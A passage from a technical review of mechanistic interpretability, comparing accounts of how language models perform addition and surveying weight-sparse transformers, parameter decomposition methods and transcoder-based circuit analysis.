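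The number of rules depends on what counts as one rule. "The answer ends in 5" and "the answer ends in 6" could be two rules, or two cases of the single rule "add the last digits". The number of rule types can't grow, because the researchers fixed the list in advance. A curve for rules should therefore count specific rules, such as a remainder of 2 after division by 5. It should also show separately the neurons that match no rule, since all the growth could be among them.

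### Addition on a clock

The best-known algorithm that researchers have found in a trained network does modular addition, in which counting starts again at zero after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 is 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed an explanation of how small one-layer transformers learn to do this. The network represents each number as an angle, like the hand of a clock, and adds the two angles. It uses several clocks that turn at different speeds. If counting restarts after $p$ numbers, the score of a possible answer $c$ is roughly

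$$\text{logit}(c) \propto \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ runs over the speeds. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer, while for wrong answers most of them are lower and partly cancel out. One formula covers every problem, so this is a compact algorithm by any reasonable standard.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that much larger models use a version of the same method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent a number $a$ largely by nine quantities:

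$$B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first of the nine values is the number itself, which gives its position on a line, and the other eight are its coordinates on four circles with different periods $T$. The circle with $T = 10$ tracks the last digit, and the one with $T = 2$ tracks whether the number is even. Together, the line and the circles form a kind of helix.

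To test whether GPT-J uses these quantities, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a problem with a different first number and then restored the original number's activations at one layer. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. Restoring only the part the helix describes raised it by 7.21, and restoring a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of the information about the number that the model uses.

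In GPT-J, heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$, and later blocks convert this into the answer. When the team set all but 4,587 neurons, 1% of the total, to their averages, GPT-J still answered 80% of the problems. They then described the input to each of these 4,587 neurons with one formula, a sum of straight lines and cosines in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Replacing the real inputs with the formula's values preserved about 75% of the performance.

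This account is simple in its nine quantities and the way the model combines them, but its formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron. That makes about 124,000 for all 4,587 neurons, more than a table of the 10,000 answers would need. Someone who counted the neurons would see thousands of components that respond to different problems.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$. They also say that the clock could be one of several methods working together. Other researchers found that even one-layer networks don't all learn the same method, and that some use an algorithm called the Pizza instead.

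### Where the two accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement between Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark is about how to describe the same kind of neuron. If a neuron's input rises and falls with $a+b$ in a cycle of ten and peaks at 5, 15 and 25, the neuron will be most active when the answer ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a digit-pattern heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say the neuron reads a clock. A cycle of two gives a rule about even and odd numbers, and the straight line or the cycle of 100 can give a rule about ranges. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the versions of Llama they used were closely related.

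Some of the rules don't fit the clocks as easily. Nikankin and colleagues kept divisors such as 7 and 13 in their list but dropped 12 and 14 because no neuron matched them, so some neurons apparently respond to remainders after division by 7 or 13. Clocks with cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 don't explain those responses. These rules may belong to multiplication or division, where the helix also does worse. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests on integer division and on multiplying by 1.5, the helix explained less than the general-purpose summary.

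The two accounts disagree about what happens in between. Independent heuristics would each detect their own pattern and add their own contribution to the answer, whereas the clock algorithm first builds a shared representation of $a+b$ that many later neurons use. The evidence for a shared representation is good in GPT-J, where nine quantities that depend on $a+b$ sometimes describe the activations at the last token better than a 27-dimensional summary does. It is weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which is close to the model that Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied. Each team may therefore be roughly right about the model it mainly studied.

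*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay on how to interpret neural networks, makes the line between one algorithm and many heuristics even less clear. It defines a heuristic as a simple local function whose output later layers can use, and suggests that networks generalise by combining known heuristics in new ways. On this definition, the steps of an algorithm are heuristics too. The growth curve then depends on whether a new kind of input needs new heuristics or only new combinations of old ones. In the second case, the number of neurons could level off while the number of edges keeps rising, so both are worth plotting.

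### Two pathways and three columns

Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku have elements of both accounts. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as showing one pathway that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 leave only 95. The last-digit pathway contains lookup features, including one in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

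A lookup table for last digits needs at most 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of digits, however long the numbers are, so this part of the union should saturate. Schoolchildren memorise the same table and then use it in column addition, so finding a lookup table in a model doesn't rule out an algorithm that relies on it.

Baeumel and colleagues looked for separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, using three-digit additions and subtractions without carries. They selected neurons whose activations best distinguished between the digit pairs in a given column. Then they replaced the activations of one column's group with those from another problem. In their example, the original problem is 347 + 231, which is 578. Replacing only the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512, which is 773, changes the model's answer to 573.

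In Llama3-8B, replacing the hundreds group raised the probability of the expected mixed answer from 0.23% to 45.79%. The model gave that answer on 68.5% of the problems, compared with 51% when the units group was replaced and 33% when the tens group was. In the larger Llama3-70B, the rates were only 15% to 33.5%. Because Llama3-8B writes each three-digit answer as a single token, its output format doesn't force it to treat the columns separately, so the result is good evidence that it partly does.

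However, the groups are very large. In Llama3-8B's addition circuits, on average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer belonged to one of the digit groups. We also can't tell from these experiments how the neurons in a group produce the right digit. They could use a clock with a cycle of ten, or the digit-pattern rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe, since a neuron for "6 in the tens place" would fit well into a tens group.

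Baeumel and colleagues also found much less sharing between operators. Addition and subtraction had only 9% to 20% of a layer's top 100 neurons in common, depending on the column. This doesn't contradict the result from Nikankin and colleagues, who chose neurons by their effect on the answer, while Baeumel and colleagues chose them by how well they separate digit pairs. The size of the union over several operators could therefore depend on how a researcher selects the neurons.

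### Othello moves and look-ahead in chess

OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of random legal moves. Earlier work had shown that its activations contain a representation of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) looks at how the network computes that representation and uses it to pick moves.

A move is legal if the empty square is next to a straight line of the opponent's pieces with one of the player's own pieces at the far end. This one rule covers the whole board but expands into 1,036 specific arrangements. The researchers found 610 neurons that detect such arrangements almost perfectly, each for a single target square. In three of the eight layers, neurons of this kind covered 75% of the arrangements, or 91% with a slightly looser standard. Ablating them in the middle layers had a small but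 specific effect, lowering the probability of the target square by an average of 1.5% while barely changing other squares.

They also found rules for updating the board. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. The rule doesn't work for the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. The researchers' best guess was that the network relies on many independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also has a succinct algorithm.

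OthelloGPT shows that the number of heuristics doesn't have to keep growing. Its number of rules for legal moves has to level off because there are only 1,036 arrangements to detect. The network also generalises very well, since its top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. Nikankin and colleagues similarly argue that heuristics can be enough for legal moves because the board is limited, but that no heuristic is likely to work for every possible sum.

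The network may not have had a better option than many heuristics. A commenter on the post pointed out that a transformer can't feed its finished representation of an earlier board into the early layers that process the next move. Even a general test for legal moves would have to run separately for every square, so it might need about as many components as a list of special cases. If so, a long list of neurons reflects the architecture and isn't evidence that the network failed to find the general rule.

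Some board-game networks use more than simple rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network behind the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents future optimal moves, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in certain positions.

### Stable circuits and accuracy

Sun proposes to predict generalisation from how consistently a model uses its circuit. He divides a task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and gives every edge a score for its average importance on each subtask. He calls the full list of scores a soft circuit, because it doesn't cut off the less important edges. The rank correlation $\rho$ between two such lists measures how similar the circuits are. A model is stable to degree $\varepsilon$ if

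$$\min_{\text{ways of dividing the task}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon$$

where $c_s$ is the soft circuit for subtask $s$, and the average runs over random pairs of subtasks. Taking the minimum means that the circuits have to agree however the researcher divides the task, out of all the divisions considered.

Sun tested this on Gemma 2 2B with numbers of one to eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks. When he linked every pair of subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five families, including one for numbers of equal length, one for a longer first number, and one for a longer second number.

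A model that had fully learned addition would treat 12345 + 67 and 67 + 12345 alike. Gemma's circuits for the two orders were often in different families, and its accuracy differed by more than 20 points in some cases, usually being higher when the longer number came first. Sun takes this as evidence that an unstable circuit is associated with poor generalisation. He reports similar links for logical expressions and questions about sports, and finds that prompting a model to reason step by step can make its circuit more stable.

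The accuracy gap between the two orders is a real failure, and it is consistent with the difference in circuits. It is less clear whether instability caused the failure. If the model cannot solve a problem, its edge scores may be mostly noise, so poor accuracy could cause unstable circuits rather than result from them. Comparing only subtasks with similar accuracy would help separate these explanations.

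The number of families also depends on the cut-off. At 0.4 all 64 subtasks form one family, and as the cut-off approaches 1 almost every subtask is its own family. A rank correlation over more than 79,000 edges gives a lot of weight to the order of edges that hardly matter. It also compares circuits only two at a time, so we can't use it to predict how large the union will become.

Some change in the circuit between subtasks would be normal even for a perfect algorithm. Gemma reads numbers digit by digit, so the matching digits are different distances apart in problems of different lengths, and the model may need different heads to combine them. Before calling a correlation of 0.5 low, we'd need to know how much circuits vary in a model known to add correctly at every length.

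### What to measure beside the curve

The most useful further test is to plot a second curve on inputs outside the original range. A researcher could build the union from numbers up to 99, freeze it, and then trace problems with numbers from 100 to 300. The earlier table lists very different predictions for heuristics and column addition. The first tests should use only numbers that the model reads as single tokens, because splitting numbers into several tokens may add components unrelated to the method of adding. A coverage test on the larger numbers can show whether the model needs the new components.

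A researcher can also leave the original range by changing the form of a problem, for example by writing "three plus five" or a line of code. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant* (2026) studies this kind of change for the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified. If a model used separate neurons for each form, a union built from symbols alone would miss most of the neurons the model needs for the other forms. But the model might still use the same method for every form, so the researcher would also have to compare the rules.

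This is why the growth curve should come with counts of the specific rules and of the neurons that fit none of them. Trying hundreds of candidate rules on the same data can produce matches by chance, so a researcher can match neurons to rules on half of the problems and check the matches on the other half.

Errors can also help distinguish a single algorithm from a collection of heuristics. Suppose a model gets 36 + 59 wrong. An answer of 85 could come from column addition without the carry, but also from a correct last digit combined with a bad estimate of the sum's size. An answer of 94 or 96 suggests that the estimate was about right and the last digit was wrong, perhaps because a circular representation of the last digit was slightly off. The pattern over hundreds of errors might be decisive, though a single error rarely is.

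Nikankin and colleagues tried a simpler version of this with 50 correct and 50 incorrect problems. If the model failed because it lacked heuristics for some problems, the incorrect problems should have had fewer matching neurons, but on average they had more. Those neurons did contribute slightly less to the right answer's logit. This is only weak evidence for the heuristics account, because almost any mechanism should favor the right answer less on problems the model gets wrong. A stronger test would use the heuristics to predict which wrong number the model will write.

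Finally, we need reference curves from networks whose method we already know. Small networks trained on modular addition are an obvious choice, because researchers have worked out the algorithm in some of them. These networks often "grok", meaning they first memorise their training examples and only much later learn to solve new ones. Tracing the same network before and after that change, with the same method and stopping rule, would give one curve for memorisation and one for an algorithm. A network trained on random answers would give another curve for memorisation, since it has no general procedure to learn. Including networks that use the Pizza algorithm as well as the Clock would show whether two algorithms for the same task give different curves.

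A large language model may still behave differently, because it has far more neurons to spare than a one-layer network. For a closer comparison, a researcher could teach two copies of the same large model invented operations on pairs of numbers. One operation would follow a simple rule, and the other would assign a random answer to each pair. If the two growth curves were similar, the researcher couldn't use their shape to tell an algorithm from a lookup table in that model.

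## Keeping the union small by training or by decomposing the weights

A union of thousands of neurons is hard to study, whether the model uses them for one algorithm or many heuristics. Researchers have tried to avoid such unions by training models with far fewer connections, splitting the weights of existing models into better units, and reading connections directly from the weights instead of tracing more prompts.

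To judge these attempts, we need to know both how many components are in the circuit for a single prompt and how many are in the union over the whole dataset, because it is easy to improve one number by making the other worse. If a million prompts each had a component of their own, every circuit would have one component and the union would have a million. If we called the whole model one component, both numbers would be 1 but we would have explained nothing, so the components also have to be simple.

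### Training most weights to be zero

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron is connected to every entry of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models with very few such connections on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and lowered the share they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left.

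They then wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quote. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, they optimise one set of masks for the whole task, as Edge Pruning does, but the masks apply to nodes instead of edges and are the same at every token position. They fix a deleted node's activation at its average over the training data. They usually target a cross-entropy of 0.15, at which the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

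On average across the tasks, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from dense models that predict code equally well. Ablating a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

Each mask has to serve every prompt of a task, so these sizes are for the whole dataset, and there are no per-prompt circuits to compare them with. As with Edge Pruning, the masks can leave out a node that only a few prompts need. However, replacing activations with an average over all the training data keeps some nodes that swapping activations between paired prompts would miss. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping would miss the nodes that carry the name, even though their activations differ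 between pairs. Gao and colleagues found that swapping gave better scores but less satisfactory circuits.

They interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

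The second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and a second head converts this average into a yes-or-no signal. If this explanation is right, a long nested list should cause errors, because the extra tokens dilute the average. Such lists did cause errors, both in the full model and in dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about inputs outside the task is better evidence for the explanation than another faithfulness score. The simplified circuit has seven nodes and four edges, but the researchers had to remove some redundant parts by hand to make it that small.

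In the third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable, one head copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its value. A later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The paper describes this circuit as only partly interpretable.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and nobody has yet kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. As a possible workaround, they trained a sparse model together with a dense one and learned maps between their activations. In two tests, they changed one node in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, whose answer moved in the expected direction. They call these results preliminary.

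A union of circuits can't contain more edges than the model has nonzero weights, and a sparse model has far fewer of these than a dense model of the same size. Gao and colleagues have shown small circuits for 20 narrow tasks, taken one at a time. They have released the circuits, so anyone could combine them to see how much the tasks share.

### Twelve neurons per prompt, 40,960 to choose from

The model in *Sparse Transformer* has sparse activations instead of sparse weights. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active keep their activations at each token. It was trained on short children's stories.

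The researchers built a circuit for each of 16 prompts, such as "She planted a seed and watered it every". They added neurons until the circuit, with all other neurons set to zero, gave the right word at least 95% of its usual probability. Fifteen prompts reached this level within the limit of 50 neurons. The median circuit had 12 neurons, the smallest had 3 and the largest had 49. These counts exclude attention heads.

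The paper doesn't report how much the circuits overlap, but their sizes imply that the union contains between 49 and 207 neurons. Even the upper limit, which assumes that no two circuits share a neuron, is a small share of the total, at half a percent. But 16 unrelated prompts with confident answers aren't enough to tell how the union would grow over thousands of prompts.

The design gives some reason to expect the union to grow a lot. Only eight of 8,192 neurons are active on each token, so the average neuron is active on about one token in a thousand, about as often as the rare components in the invented tail task. Only 3.5% of the neurons are practically never active, so about 39,500 are active somewhere in the stories and could join the union, though not all of them need to matter for the next word.

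The researchers also trained 35 versions with different numbers of neurons and different activation limits. By their fitted formula, cutting the active neurons per layer from 64 to eight without making predictions worse takes about 2.3 times as many neurons in total, which gives the union a larger pool to draw on. A smaller, dense layer of 1,024 neurons learned to imitate one of the sparse layers fairly accurately, but each of its neurons drew mostly on about 150 different sparse ones, and the dense neurons were much harder to interpret.

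### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition is meant to find better units in an already trained model. It writes the weights as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input.

Dan Braun and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. Each part covers the whole network and takes up as much memory as the original model. On each input, APD keeps the *k* parts with the highest attribution scores and trains them to reproduce the model's output. The researcher has to choose *k* in advance, and choosing it badly produces poor parts.

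Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these large parts with much smaller ones. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) writes each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each part measures how far the incoming activation points in one direction, $v_c$, and writes a corresponding amount of another direction, $u_c$. For every input $x$, a small trained network estimates how much each part matters, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each part by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays intact, while a part with an importance of 0 may be absent, fully present or anything in between. Training minimises a weighted sum of three main terms:

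$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\Big\|W^l - \sum_c u^l_c v_c^{l\top}\Big\|^2}_{\text{parts add up to the weights}} \qquad \underbrace{D\big(f(x\,|\,W_{\text{masked}}),\, f(x\,|\,W)\big)}_{\text{output stays the same}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{l,c} |g^l_c(x)|^p}_{\text{few parts matter on } x}$$

Here $l$ runs over the weight matrices, $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $p$ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. A fourth term repeats the output test, masking only one layer at a time.

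### Why sparsity on each input is not enough

The last of the three terms counts the parts needed on one input. It doesn't count how many different parts the whole dataset needs, and on its own it can reward a larger number of them.

Suppose a piece of a model copies a pair of numbers unchanged, and the dataset contains 12 pairs. Drawn as arrows, they all have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 15°, 30° and so on up to 165°. Two parts, one for each number, are enough for the whole dataset, and most inputs need both. But we could use 12 parts, one for each angle, so that every input needs only its own. This lowers the average number of parts per input from 1.8 to 1 but raises the total from two to 12.

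These 12 parts add up to six times the original matrix, which the first term penalises. We can avoid the penalty by adding two more parts that subtract the surplus and never count as important. The parts then add up to the original matrix, and each input gets the right output from one part with all the others removed. The decomposition passes these tests perfectly, although it uses 14 parts where two are enough.

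The random masks prevent this. If all 12 parts are present but the two correcting parts are absent, the output is six times too large. If an input's own part is present with only the correcting parts, the output is −4 times the correct value. Splitting a mechanism this way works only if we always remove the unneeded parts together, but SPD requires that we can remove them in any combination.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on a toy network trained to compress five input values into two numbers and then recover them. They allowed SPD 20 parts. Five each learned to handle one input, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

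The second toy model, from *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025), is a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. It was trained on sequences of random tokens in which a marker appears twice, the second time at the end, and it has to repeat the token that followed the first marker. Five of its six decomposed matrices needed one part each. The sixth, which carries the token's identity to the end of the sequence, used about five parts on an average sequence and 11 over the dataset. The total is about 10 parts per sequence and 16 for the whole task. It is small because tokens share parts. With a separate part for each of the 128 tokens, the sixth matrix alone would have needed 128.

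Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active parts in total. Suppressing the few that were specific to one athlete mostly affected the model's prediction of that athlete's sport. But a decomposition that only has to work on two sentences can easily be small. With so little data, the unused parts could also learn a new way to produce the answers, so they added a loss term to discourage this.

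### 205 parts per token, 9,972 in all

The broadest test so far is by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of texts, and decomposed 24 of its weight matrices. Their method, VPD, uses SPD's random masks and also searches for the combination of unneeded parts that most damages the output.

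The decomposition allowed 38,912 parts, and 9,972 were still in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or about 2%, at each token position. A whole prompt needs more parts than a single position. If every part were equally common and positions were independent, 100 tokens would use about 87% of the 9,972. The real figure is probably well below that because usage is very uneven. For example, two parts that together make heads attend to recent tokens matter at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions.

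The total seems to depend more on the model than on how many parts the researchers allow. When they varied the limit from half to four times the original, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. These counts are lower than 9,972 because the researchers used a different cut-off for "in use". The stable count is much better evidence of a finite list than a growth curve that flattens because there are no components left to add.

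It is less clear whether the list is small. It has 9,972 parts, not many fewer than the model's 12,288 neurons, though it also covers the attention layers. VPD's training does not directly penalise the total number of parts, and one term even favours splitting parts that are used often. For each part, the term adds a penalty proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of positions at which the part is needed. A part needed at 1,000 positions gives a value of about 9,967, while two parts needed at 500 positions each give about 8,969 together. This is meant to separate unrelated functions that happen to fit into one part, but it lengthens the list, and only the ablation tests discourage needless splitting.

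A union of circuits normally needs its own ablation test. VPD would also make this test unnecessary if the parts a prompt doesn't need can be present or absent in any combination. Any set containing the parts a prompt needs would then work on that prompt, so the union of circuits for a thousand prompts would work on all thousand.

In practice the condition holds only approximately. The original model's average prediction loss is 2.71. With only the needed parts present, the loss rises to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The search for harmful combinations also succeeds if it runs long enough. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the output no longer resembled the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, but it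 is unclear how much resistance a union needs to be safe.

VPD therefore gives a stable list on broad data, but for a small model and with a noticeable loss of accuracy. Decomposing a large model this way would take a vast amount of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs and leaving the rest in one large catch-all part. They used this method to extract a submodel that handles only CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The method is designed to give a short list for a narrow task, and it leaves the catch-all part unexplained.

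### Reading connections instead of tracing prompts

The remaining approach is meant to avoid the growing union by describing all possible connections at once. This is difficult with ordinary MLP blocks because one feature's effect on another depends on which neurons are active, and so changes with the prompt.

Transcoders, whose features take the place of an MLP block, remove this difficulty. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda showed in 2024 that the contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ at the same token position then splits into two factors:

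$$\text{contribution}_{s \to t}(x) = a_s(x) \cdot (d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The activation $a_s(x)$ depends on the prompt, but the connection $d_s \cdot e_t$ is the same for every prompt. It measures how well the direction that $s$ writes matches the direction that $t$ reads. If the connection is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2 and an activation of zero contributes nothing. Xuyang Ge and colleagues proposed a similar approach in the same year, for circuits on single inputs as well as global ones. In both approaches, a researcher can calculate all of these connections without running any prompts. Connections between different positions are harder to calculate because they also depend on where the attention heads attend.

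There are far too many connections. With 10,000 features in each of two layers, there are 100 million, and almost none is exactly zero, because two random directions in a residual stream of 768 numbers typically overlap by about 0.04. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference in their 2025 work on attribution graphs. They point out that two features can have a strong connection even though they are never active together, in which case the connection never affects the model's output.

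They therefore weight each connection by how strongly the two features are active together on real text:

$$w^{\text{global}}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

This gives a weight of zero to pairs that are never active together, but the weights again depend on the dataset, and averaging again makes large but rare contributions look small. If $t$ always has the same activation when it is active, and $s$ contributes 2 on one in a thousand of those occasions, the global weight is only 0.002. Gao and colleagues describe the resulting weights as quite noisy and say that a clean circuit still requires tracing each prompt.

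The connections also depend on how well the transcoder has learned the features' directions. *Sparse Transformer* tested this on a model whose neurons had known true directions, using a transcoder with exactly the right number of features for one layer. On average, the best match for each neuron had a cosine similarity of 0.71 for the direction the neuron writes and 0.56 for the direction it reads, where 1 is a perfect match. This was clearly better than a sparse autoencoder, but a connection calculated from two such directions could still be far off.

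Transcoders also have no natural total number of features. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same model they had decomposed, nearly all the features were used at both sizes. They confirmed that the larger transcoders were splitting features rather than finding new ones. A map of connections could therefore cover broad data, but it would keep growing with transcoder size, and nobody appears to have reduced such a map to a small union.

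This may work better in weight-sparse models, because most of their connections are exactly zero. The four main components of the circuit for closing strings have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a researcher could understand this circuit without any prompts from the task. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits, whose main components have 283 and 100 edges.
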